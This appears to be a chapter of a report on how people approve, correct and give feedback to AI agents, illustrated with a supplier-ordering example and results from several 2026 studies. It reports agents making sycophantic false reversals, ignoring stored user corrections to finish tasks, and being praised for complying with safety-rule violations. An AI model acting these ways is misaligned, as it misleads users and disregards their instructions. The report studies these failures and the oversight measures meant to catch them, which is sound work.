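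The model was right in 85.1 per cent of cases. It allowed 15.2 per cent of the requests that people had refused. When it was limited to high-confidence predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but it covered just 25.9 per cent of requests and left the rest to the user. The test included only requests where people had chosen to always or never share the data, which are probably easier to predict than undecided cases.

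For a user with no past decisions, the model's accuracy was 66.9 per cent. People had allowed 69 per cent of the requests in the data, so a program that allowed every request would have been slightly more accurate. But it would also have allowed every request that people wanted to refuse, whereas the model wrongly allowed about 31 per cent of them. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether such a model protects users.

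Past approvals may also be poor training data. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than trust. If the manager has approved the last 50 orders without reading them, a model trained on those answers will learn to approve the next one too.

### Approving in batches or undoing afterwards

An agent can ask for one decision on a whole plan instead of a dozen on its steps. Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that they do engage with them but doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. Approving only the plan also means losing the detail described earlier, because the plan names no supplier or price.

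An agent can also hold similar actions so that a person can review them together. If the manager looks at ten orders together at four o'clock, an order for 20,000 boxes will stand out among orders for 2,000. But every order then waits until four, which is too late if a quote expires at noon, and an "Approve all" button would bring back the habit of approving without looking.

When an action is easy to reverse, letting people undo it can replace asking for permission first. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside a project because developers can review them later and restore earlier versions with version control. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, 34 of 175 usable answers included ways to limit or reverse the damage from mistakes. Few agent actions appear irreversible, so undo could replace many approval requests.

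Being able to undo an agent's work lets people check it later, but someone still has to notice the mistake. Restoring a file a week later may also erase good changes made since. And undo can't take back a customer list that the agent has emailed to the wrong address.

### Auditing the approvals

A firm can also check whether its approvers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. These are only warning signs, because a manager who orders the same boxes every month may need just five seconds to check the form, and someone who takes longer may have been on the phone instead of reviewing.

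Planted errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, give a more direct measure. The firm could occasionally insert wrong orders that the software will never send, and count how many the manager stops. It would need a fair number of them for a precise estimate. If the manager stops 12 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. Each planted order also takes up the manager's time, and staff may resent secret tests.

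For reviewers whose attention has dropped, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes adding deliberate friction to approvals or rotating people between tasks. Friction slows down good requests as well as bad ones, so it makes sense only for the few requests that could do serious harm. Rotation requires a second person who knows enough about boxes and suppliers to spot a wrong order, and a small firm may not have one.

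## Asking for changes: when feedback helps and how well agents revise

A manager who notices that the comparison leaves out delivery charges still needs the agent to fix it. By then the agent may have based much of its work on the incomplete prices, and it may damage other parts of the recommendation while correcting them. Several experiments from 2026 measure how much less a correction helps when it comes late, and how often a revision makes something else worse.

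### Why an early answer is worth more

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents 84 tasks whose instructions lacked something important: the goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or the context. The tasks came from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas (short jobs with online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real programs).

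The researchers first gave each agent the complete instruction and counted its actions. They then gave it the incomplete instruction and supplied the missing piece after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of that number of actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." In other runs, they never supplied the missing piece. The agent couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether it noticed the gap. The researchers made over 6,000 runs, with three attempts at each combination of task, model and timing. The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

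| Test and missing piece | Complete instruction | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

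On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal almost made up for the incomplete instruction when the agent received it 10 per cent of the way through. At 30 per cent, about a quarter of the benefit remained, and from 70 per cent onwards the answer no longer helped.

Gulati and colleagues explain this by how far the agent has committed itself. Let V(0) be the value of an answer at the start, and C(t) the share of the work at time t that already rests on a guess. Then

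**V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))**

If an answer would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points at the start, it can add at most 10 points once three-quarters of the work rests on a wrong guess. The formula assumes that the agent cannot redo its work. That is true of a sent email, but an agent with enough time can rewrite a report.

Nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal, so C(t) rises quickly when the goal is unclear. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but without further guidance the agents produced JSON, which is meant for programs. Agents told at 10 per cent that the user wanted CSV, a spreadsheet format, used it from the start. When told at 50 per cent, two of three models had to throw away three to five actions. When told at 90 per cent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

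Agents can often find a missing input on their own. In another task, the instruction mentioned a customer database but not which table held the customers. The agents listed the tables, looked at their columns and eventually found the right one. Telling them which table to use would have saved them the search, but much of their work was useful without that answer.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs keep their value until about halfway through, but their figures support this only weakly. On MCP-Atlas, the success rate was 36 per cent with an answer at the halfway point and 33 per cent with no answer. The difference was larger on SWE-Bench Pro, where the rates were 79 and 63 per cent.

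The 10 per cent limit for goals is not a general rule either. MCP-Atlas tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so the 10 per cent mark usually came after the first action. On SWE-Bench Pro, where some tasks took over 100 actions, an answer about the goal at the 70 per cent mark still raised the success rate from 46 to 81 per cent. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with complete instructions, and timing made no clear difference. The samples are also small. The MCP-Atlas figures for goals come from 18 combinations of task and model, so one success moves them by more than five percentage points.

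### Whether a late answer does harm

A late answer can be worse than none if the agent adjusts its existing work instead of redoing it. In an example from Gulati and colleagues, the user forgot to say that all figures in a budget report should be in thousands. Agents that learned this halfway through tried to rescale the figures they had already written, and sometimes introduced rounding errors or inconsistent formatting.

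In the paper's table, every answer about a goal, input or constraint that came after the midpoint on SWE-Bench Pro was better than no answer. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. The clearest case of harm is an answer about inputs at the 90 per cent mark on MCP-Atlas, where success was 25 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without an answer, a difference of about two combinations out of 28. A manager who remembers a requirement late should therefore still mention it, and ask the agent to redo the affected part instead of adjusting it.

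Late answers also waste work. When the answer came 90 per cent of the way through a task on TheAgentCompany, 21.7 per cent of the agent's earlier actions were ones that a fully instructed agent would not have taken, compared with none when it came at 10 per cent. This measure overstates the waste somewhat because it includes searches from which the agent learned something.

Users can't rely on agents to ask in time. In 300 further sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions and told them that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3 per cent of its sessions, compared with 11 per cent, although the two models differ in other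 ways. Newer versions of all three models may ask earlier.

### What can wait for follow-up feedback

Follow-up feedback comes later than any of these answers, because the agent has already delivered. In return, the user has a result to look at, and people often discover what they want only when they see it. So it makes sense to settle some things in advance and leave others for later:

| What is open | In the supplier task | When to settle it |
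|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the work | Whether price or speed of delivery matters more | Before the agent starts |
| A rule that excludes options | The boxes must ship this month | Before the agent starts, or when the first quote shows that it matters |
| Where to find something | Which folder holds last year's orders | In the first half of the work, if the agent can't find it |
| Presentation | Whether the recommendation begins with a summary | After delivery |
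| Details of a step that is hard to undo | The delivery address | Before that step |

Delivery charges can change which supplier to choose, so the manager can leave them to follow-up feedback only if the agent holds the order until then. When an agent can't tell how much depends on a missing detail, it should get that detail before doing anything irreversible.

An agent can also get some follow-up feedback sooner by showing a small part of the result before finishing the rest. If it shows the manager the completed row for supplier A before collecting the other quotes, the manager may notice the missing charges while only one row needs changing.

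### Why users give feedback that an agent can't use

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes four features of good feedback from education research: it refers to the goal, specifies what to change, is clear, and comes in stages so that the recipient can revise and try again. People can give this kind of feedback to colleagues and pupils but seldom give it to chatbots. The paper cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which roughly 4 per cent contained any feedback, and much of that was as vague as "The flow is not natural".

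To find out why, they interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks. Many had learned that feedback wasn't worth the effort. When a chatbot lost track of the goal, they started a new conversation or finished the work themselves. One participant gave up if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. Others found it too much work to check whether the chatbot had incorporated a correction, and settled for what one called a "gut check".

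Some users knew an answer was wrong but couldn't explain why, and the chatbot didn't ask. Many simply sent the same request again. One hesitated to give feedback unless it contained very precise instructions, because otherwise the chatbot "messes everything up". Several of the inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface in which users can highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or undo a change. Users can also open a panel and answer short questions from the model until a vague complaint becomes a usable instruction. Twenty people wrote one text with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, and the researchers classified the participants' comments.

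| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that refer to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Comments that say specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Clear comments | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of a comment | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The difference in clarity was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers used length to measure whether people gave feedback in stages, but people can also give a long comment all at once, so staged feedback remains largely untested.

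Better feedback did not make participants noticeably more satisfied with the text, which they rated 3.91 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. Nobody rated the finished texts independently. The findings also may not apply to agents, because the participants were writing with a chatbot, and an agent that has visited a dozen websites has more places where something could have gone wrong.

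### Questions that draw out usable feedback

Suppose the manager reads the recommendation for supplier B and replies only "This isn't quite right." The agent could rewrite the whole document and hope for the best, or it could ask one of these questions:

| Question | What the answer supplies |
|---|---|
| "Do you disagree with choosing B, or is the problem how I've presented the comparison?" | The link to the goal |
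| "Which figure or sentence looks wrong?" | A specific place to change |
| "When you say B is too expensive, do you mean per box or including delivery?" | A clear meaning for a vague word |
| "Should I correct the totals first and leave the layout until you've seen them?" | An order for the changes |

Asking all four questions at once would put the work back on the manager. The agent should start with the one whose answer would change the result most, which here is the first. If it already suspects the cause, it can do better by naming it, because a manager who struggles to describe what is missing can still recognise it. For example, the agent could ask, "The prices leave out delivery. Is that the problem?"

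The agent should also ask users what to keep. One user of FeedbackGPT liked being able to mark good passages as well as bad ones, because it made them confident that the model would not change the good ones. Experiments with longer reports show that users have reason to worry about such unwanted changes.

### Research reports lose what nobody complained about

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each research question came with a list of points that experts thought a good answer should cover. After the first draft, the agent received one of three kinds of feedback. Content feedback asked for a listed point the draft had missed. Format feedback asked for a change in presentation, such as bullet points or a short summary. The third kind was a general request to reflect on the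 report and revise it.

The agents usually did what the feedback asked. They fully covered the missing point in over 90 per cent of cases and followed format requests about as often. But after content feedback, the reports also got worse on an average of 31 per cent of the points they had previously covered at least in part. The figure was 21 per cent after format feedback, which should not affect the content, and lowest after the general request, at about 13 per cent.

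These losses can easily outweigh the gain. If a report covers ten points and the user asks for an eleventh, a typical revision adds that point and weakens three others. Four of the five agents covered less overall after content feedback than before. A language model graded the reports, so inconsistent grading may explain some of the losses, but probably not most.

Revision also made citations worse. After content feedback, the share of OpenAI's cited claims supported by their sources fell by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. Perplexity's agent left out citations in 68 per cent of the reports it revised after the general request. A user who looked only at the text of a revised report might not notice that the evidence was missing.

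Further rounds of feedback didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues compared each agent with an ideal one that fulfils every request and loses nothing. By turn 4 (the first draft was turn 1), the agents' coverage was 9 to 26 per cent below the ideal. Three of the agents improved gradually, while the other two made little progress or got worse. Agents also undid earlier corrections. At turn 2, Perplexity's agent had met 90 per cent of the requests so far, but at turn 4 its draft met only 66 per cent of all requests, even though the agent could still read the earlier feedback.

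When one message asked for several missing points, coverage rose more and the agents did less damage to the rest of the work. This seems to conflict with the advice to give feedback in stages. A reasonable compromise is to collect all the complaints about one version, send them together, and wait for the new version before commenting again. For example, a manager who wants delivery charges, a note on box strength and a shorter summary would ask for all three in one message.

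### Turning feedback into a plan

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, another language model turned the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan before the agent saw it. In the second, a separate model with a search tool revised the report instead of the agent that had written it. The table shows the share of previously covered points that got worse after content feedback, on 75 questions.

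| Agent | No remedy | Editing plan | Separate reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| DR Tulu | 25.6% | 14.1% | 9.5% |

With either remedy, OpenAI's reports also gained coverage overall instead of losing it. But the share of cited claims with real support fell by 26 points with the plan and by 30 with the separate reviser, compared with 22 without a remedy.

The OpenAI agent ran on o4-mini, an older and relatively small model, and newer agents may revise more carefully. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. In the study, teams of coding agents, organised in ten different ways, built a messaging service and received a score and detailed comments after each round. With Claude Opus 4.8, all ten teams scored higher in the third round than in the first. With GPT-5.5,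 nine of ten did, but three teams scored lower in the third round than in the second, so their last version wasn't their best. One of these three scored 81, then 91, then 79 out of 100.

### Code gets harder to change with every round

In software, users can test whether earlier features still work after each revision. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to evaluate 13 coding agents on 26 projects, each with 5 to 15 rounds. In each round, the agent had to change its existing program in response to a new request, which added a feature, corrected earlier behaviour or conflicted with an earlier requirement. The tests covered the new request and all earlier requirements that still applied. If the program failed, the attempt ended and all later rounds counted as failed.

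With four attempts at each project, the agents passed 46.7 per cent of first rounds, 26.9 per cent of third rounds and 21.3 per cent of fifth rounds. Because a failure ends the attempt, the rate would fall this much even if agents that had passed every earlier round passed each new one about 82 per cent of the time, so the fall doesn't prove that later requests were harder.

A second measurement gives better evidence. The researchers had the agents attempt each request on a correct program that someone else had prepared. The agents could then pass 57 per cent of the rounds they had failed on their own program. This share was only 15 per cent for first rounds but above 80 per cent beyond the twelfth. So the agents could often carry out a late request, but failed because of the state of their own earlier work. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the 13 when it started from a correct program, with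 78.9 per cent, but third when it continued from its own work, with 44.0 per cent.

Agents handled additions better than changes to existing requirements. In the early rounds, they succeeded on 43 per cent of requests for additions, 32 per cent of corrections and 25 per cent of requests that conflicted with an earlier one. By far the most common failure was missing a requirement that still applied. Mid-level agents also left in old behaviour that the user had since replaced, and the strongest agents broke features that had worked before. The weaker agents might have made these mistakes too if they hadn't failed so early.

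The supplier comparison could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the manager first says price matters most, then learns that stocks are low and says speed matters most. The agent might respond by adding a column for delivery dates but still rank the suppliers by price, following a rule that no longer applies.

### Whether the revision addresses the feedback

A user might get the same improvement by asking the agent to start again. To test this, *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared having a model start afresh on each attempt with having it revise after feedback on each failure. The Seq@K metric is the share of tasks that the model solves within K attempts when it revises after feedback.

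Feedback can greatly increase the share of tasks an agent solves. On a test of reasoning in specialist fields, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50 per cent of tasks within five attempts with feedback, while fresh attempts solved at most about 14 per cent. Some models use feedback much better than others. On a set of programming tasks, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart after five fresh attempts and 51.7 points apart after five attempts with details of the failed tests. An agent that writes a good first draft may therefore be a poor choice for work that needs several revisions.

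Yen and colleagues also found that revisions don't always address the feedback, and that some models return the same answer. A revision that addresses every complaint can still fail by breaking something that was right before. Seq@K can make revising look safer than it is, because it stops as soon as an attempt passes. A manager isn't told when an attempt passes, and may ask for another change to a recommendation that was already good enough.

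The quality of the feedback mattered here too, as models repaired far more of their failures when the critic writing it could see the grading criteria. The nearest equivalent at work is a manager who tells the agent what the recommendation has to achieve.

### When the user is wrong

In all these experiments the agent received valid feedback, but users also complain about correct work. The manager may remember last year's prices and insist that supplier C is cheaper. An agent that gives in will replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the satisfied manager will probably accept it.

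Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, calls this a false reversal. The opposite mistake, a missed correction, is to leave a real error in place after the user has pointed it out. An agent can easily avoid either mistake by making the other all the time, so Bui measures both. If f is the rate of false reversals and s the share of real errors that the agent corrects,

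**balanced accuracy = ((1 − f) + s) / 2**

An agent that never changes anything (f = 0, s = 0) scores 0.5, the same as an agent that gives in to every complaint, breaking all the correct work and fixing all the errors (f = 1, s = 1).

Bui found that a bare complaint, such as "that's wrong", lowered agents' confidence in correct and incorrect work equally, so an agent can't use the drop to judge whether the user is right. Telling an agent to be more stubborn reduced false reversals, but only by making it reject valid criticism too.

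Bui's remedy is to have the agent write down its main claims before it reads the user's reply. For each claim, it records the evidence and how confident it is, from 0 to 1. A confidence of at least 0.5 counts as strong. What the agent does next depends on this record and on how specific the complaint is. In the supplier task, the rules would work like this:

| | Vague complaint: "The prices are wrong" | Specific complaint: "C quoted $1,160, not $1,260" |
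|---|---|---|
| **Strong claim:** the agent checked C's price against the quote | Keep the price and ask which figure looks wrong | Open the quote again, and change the price only if it differs |
| **Weak claim:** the agent copied C's price from a search result | Ask one question before changing anything | Correct C's price and leave the rest alone |

Bui tested how five Gemini models responded when a user wrongly criticised their work. In one test the work was a review of a change to a program, and in another it was a professional report. The table shows how often the models made a false reversal.

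| Model | Program review, no record | Program review, with record | Report, no record | Report, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.4% | 0% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.6% | 0.2% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13.2% | 0% | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.7% | 0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 8.9% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

Most of the benefit disappeared when the agent wrote the same record after reading the complaint, because agents tend to discount their earlier checks once they have read that the user is unhappy.

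The newest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, needed the remedy least and did slightly worse with it on reports. The percentages for reports are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so the drop probably comes from a single case. Bui, who works at Google, tested only Google's models, and other models may respond differently. A full record can also make an agent stick to an unfinished draft, so for coding over several rounds, Bui has the agent write a full record only if its confidence in the current work is below 0.9.

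The agent also writes the record itself. If it wrongly records that it compared C's price with the quote, it will defend the mistake more firmly than before. The rules are meant for facts, so if the manager simply prefers to deal with C, the agent has nothing to verify.

### What a sound revision round includes

Before changing anything, the agent should restate the request and say which parts it expects to change. Similar editing plans roughly halved the damage in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. A restatement also lets the user catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. The agent should work from the original request and the full feedback where it can, since Yen and colleagues found that summarising earlier attempts can lower the success rate.

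The agent should then change only those parts. Software can help by copying all other passages from the old version, so the model never rewrites them. This works for a table with a missing column, but less well if a correction affects the whole argument, such as a new price that changes the recommendation.

Next, the user needs to see the difference between the two versions, including what was removed. The software should produce this comparison directly from the files, because the agent's own list of changes will leave out any it made by accident. Sharma and colleagues recommend showing changes this way, but tested it only as part of a larger set of aids.

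Finally, the agent should recheck its work against the earlier requirements. Shen and colleagues recommend tests between rounds and an up-to-date summary of the requirements that still apply. In their experiment, agents did more than twice as well on projects that kept the requirements in a document as on the others, but only four projects did so. The summary has to show which requirements the user has replaced, or the agent will keep enforcing the old ones. If the new version fails the check and the agent can't repair it, the user should get the old version back.

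After the manager asks for delivery charges, and before any order goes out, the agent could report:

> I added a column for delivery charges, as you asked, and updated the totals. B now costs $1,320 and C costs $1,290, so I've changed my recommendation from B to C. The attached comparison shows every change. I checked again that C can supply 2,000 boxes and ship this month. I haven't asked C whether its boxes are single-wall.

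The manager can check this in a minute or two by looking at the changed lines and the two delivery charges. For a spelling correction, the changed lines alone would be enough.

If the manager has already accepted the recommendation for B, the agent has to ask again before it fills in an order to C. The manager may also want delivery charges included in every future comparison, but the agent can't assume that from a request to change this one.

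## What happens to the feedback afterwards: memory and training

Suppose the manager says, "From now on, include delivery charges whenever you compare suppliers." The agent's software can save this instruction and show it to the agent before the next comparison. The company that develops the underlying model can also use the exchange to train a new version, which would affect people who have never dealt with the mail-order firm.

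When an agent saves feedback as a note, the model has more text to read but doesn't itself change, whereas training on feedback changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. A wrong note worsens results for one user, who can correct it, but a mistake in training can affect every user, and only the company that trains the model can reverse it.

### Asking, acting and updating the memory

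*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps separate notes on each user. When a request arrives, the agent searches its notes. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question and saves the answer before it acts.

The user can object to the result afterwards. A language model then checks whether the objection contains a preference worth keeping. If it does, the agent condenses the preference into a short note and searches its memory for a similar one. If it finds one, it rewrites that note so that the memory doesn't list, for example, two different favourite drinks. Otherwise it adds the new note.

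In the paper's example, the agent asks Kate what she likes to drink, and she says Coke. The next day Kate is sleepy, the agent brings Coke without asking, and she says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by then she prefers coffee. The agent had no reason to ask that day because its notes already contained an answer.

Liang and colleagues also show mathematically why an agent needs both questions and corrections. Suppose a user sets T tasks, a fraction γ of them are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change K times. The agent asks k questions about each ambiguous task, and each question has m answers that narrow down the possibilities equally well. The expected number of mistakes then grows no faster than

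**K + γ·T·m⁻ᵏ**

For example, an agent might handle 100 orders, 20 of them ambiguous, while the user's preferences change twice. Ignoring constant factors, one question with four possible answers gives 2 + 20/4 = 7 mistakes, and two questions give about 3. More questions shrink only the second term. The first term stays as low as K (here 2) because the user corrects the agent after each change. Without corrections, the agent would keep acting on the old preference, and its mistakes would grow with the number of tasks. The result assumes that one correction is enough to fix the agent's memory.

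The researchers tested this in two simulated settings, with language models playing the users. In one, a robot fetched and placed objects for 40 users in homes and offices. In the other, an agent chose products for 20 online shoppers. The agents first learned from feedback, then did new tasks without it. The researchers then changed the users' preferences and repeated both stages.

| Feedback the agent could use | Robot, original preferences | Robot, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
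|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Answers before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the change, the robot that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. Its notes had made it confident, so it stopped asking. The shopping results fit this explanation less well. There, the agent that could only ask did much better after the change than before, although it still trailed the agent with both kinds of feedback by 14 points.

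Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the success rate by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, but it reduced early mistakes, which an agent that learns only from corrections has to make before it can learn. Avoiding those mistakes matters more for a purchase order than for a drink.

The simulated users also gave unusually helpful feedback. After a wrong purchase, a program identified the exact feature that had made the product unacceptable. Real users often give a vague complaint or none at all, so an agent would probably learn more slowly from them.

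### From a correction to a rule with a scope

An agent can record feedback accurately and still apply it to the wrong tasks. For example, a manager who wants a two-line summary on a busy day may not want one every time. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for coding agents.

The system first checks whether a message contains a possible correction. If so, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant, and it must support its interpretation with exact quotations from the user. It then identifies the behaviour the user wants, where the rule applies, and any conditions or exceptions. Finally, it compares the rule with those it already has. It removes an existing requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.

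Applied to the supplier task, the system should treat the manager's messages like this:

| The manager says | What the system should store |
|---|---|
| "Leave supplier A out of this comparison" | Nothing, because the instruction concerns one task |
| "Be brief this time" | Nothing, and any rule that asks for detail stays in force |
| "For packaging, always include delivery charges" | A rule limited to packaging orders |
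| "From now on, list delivery charges only above $20" | A revised version of that rule |
| "Not like that again" | No active rule, unless the conversation shows what "that" means |

TellOnce also tries to prepare a check for each rule. The check can be an ordinary program for a rule such as a word limit. If a rule needs interpretation, a language model checks it using a description of what counts as following the rule and what evidence to examine. The system tests each new check on three to nine examples, and a separate model call labels these examples without seeing the expected answers. If no check passes after three rounds of revision, a clear rule remains as written guidance and an unclear one stays inactive.

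In later tasks, the system selects the rules that apply and shows them to the agent. It can run checks before an action, after the agent produces a file, and before delivery. If a check fails, the system can block the action or return the work to the agent for revision, up to three times per user message. The user's current request takes precedence over any stored rule.

### Having a rule and following it

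These checks exist because agents often ignore rules available to them. Zhou and colleagues examined about two months of one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned some of these cases into 19 tasks with 29 checks and tested six models on them. The rules came from the remaining cases.

| What the agent had to work with | Preferences it followed |
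|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with scopes and checks | 70.1% |

Agents that could read every rule still broke almost half of them. Removing the irrelevant rules didn't help, so the length of the list was probably not the main problem. In some failures the agent acknowledged the correction, or even repeated it in its plan, but didn't follow it. In others it treated the preference as less important than finishing the job. The percentages reflect one person's preferences and could be quite different for someone else.

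A larger test used three models, two sets of tasks and simulated users. On one set, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in 81.5 per cent of rounds with PGMem, the best competing memory system, and in 39.2 per cent with TellOnce. When Sol received the TellOnce rules as plain text, without checks, it did so in 58.7 per cent. So roughly half of the improvement came from better rules, and the rest from selecting and checking them. On travel planning, where Sol already did well with PGMem, TellOnce reduced the rate only from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent.

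Task scores stayed about the same while the agents followed more preferences. But a rate of 39.2 per cent is still high. If an agent has said it will include delivery charges, its manager should still check for them in the next comparison.

### How feedback becomes training data

Before a company can train a model on a remark like "This isn't quite right", it has to convert the remark into a score, a comparison or a better answer for the model to imitate.

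In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then makes replies with high predicted scores more likely. A company can also train directly on preference pairs, each consisting of a chosen and a rejected reply to the same request.

| Feedback | What training can use |
|---|---|
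| Thumbs up or down | A reward, or single replies marked as good or bad |
| A choice between two replies | A preference pair |
| The user's own edit | A pair in which the edited version is the chosen reply |
| A complaint in the next message | A rejected reply, with a chosen one still to find |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on pairs. Let R⁺ be the chosen reply's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a fixed reference model, and let R⁻ be the same ratio for the rejected reply. Training reduces the loss

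**−log σ(β·(log R⁺ − log R⁻)), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)**

The constant β sets how strongly the difference affects the loss. If the model starts as a copy of the reference, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the chosen reply's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1. The formula doesn't account for whether the chosen reply is true, so that depends entirely on who or what chose it.

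Explicit judgments are informative but scarce, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*. Developers therefore also use implicit feedback, which they infer from what users do or write next. A user may rephrase the request, point out an error, supply a correction or ask for missing information. A language model can label such messages, though not very reliably.

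Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this labelling on conversations in which they had marked every user message by hand. GPT-4o-mini found 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 61 per cent of the messages it flagged did contain some. By their hand marking, more than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback. The much lower figure of 4 per cent mentioned earlier was for whole conversations in a different collection, and studies also differ in what they count as feedback.

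### What training on complaints achieved

Praise proved to be an unreliable signal for training. In one of the two collections Liu and colleagues studied, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. Rewarding every reply that users praised would reinforce this compliance.

The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, write new replies to requests where users had complained about the first reply. In one version it saw only the original request, and in another it also saw the first reply and the complaint. They then trained smaller models to imitate the new replies. The table shows the results for one of these, Vicuna-7B, using conversations from the WildChat collection. MT-Bench consists of short questions, and WildBench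 of longer and more complex requests.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised replies, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Imitate new replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Imitate new replies to requests with complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Imitate new replies that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of complaints helped most on the short questions and made results worse on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. The method that worked best on WildBench was imitating a stronger model on random requests, without using any feedback.

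Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, found a more successful use for complaints. They started from 88,920 conversations, which GPT-4 had labelled for signs of satisfaction. About 12 per cent showed dissatisfaction and 5 per cent satisfaction. The model first trained on 491 cases in which a revised reply had turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one. After that, each round had three steps:

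1. Take a reply that a user disliked as the rejected one.
2. Have the current model write a new reply, with the complaint in view and an instruction to improve, and take this as the chosen one.
3. Train on the pairs with DPO, then repeat with the updated model.

The method needs no stronger model and no reward model. It also does without any check that the new reply is better. Wang and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that it is better often enough for training to help. These are the results for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model after two rounds with all the complaints:

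| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench score | 48.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
| AlpacaEval2, share of comparisons won | 37.7% | 46.6% | 36.7% | 45.3% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 39.7% | 42.7% | 43.6% | 44.9% |

Adjusting for reply length shrinks the gains on AlpacaEval2 from about nine points to three for the smaller model and to one for the larger. Language models judge the replies in this test and tend to favour longer ones, so part of the apparent progress may come from greater length.

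SPIN, a rival method that treated the replies users were satisfied with as the preferred ones, made the models worse. The smaller model's WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 37.9 in two rounds. This may be because the replies came from older versions of ChatGPT and were no better than what the newer model could write itself.

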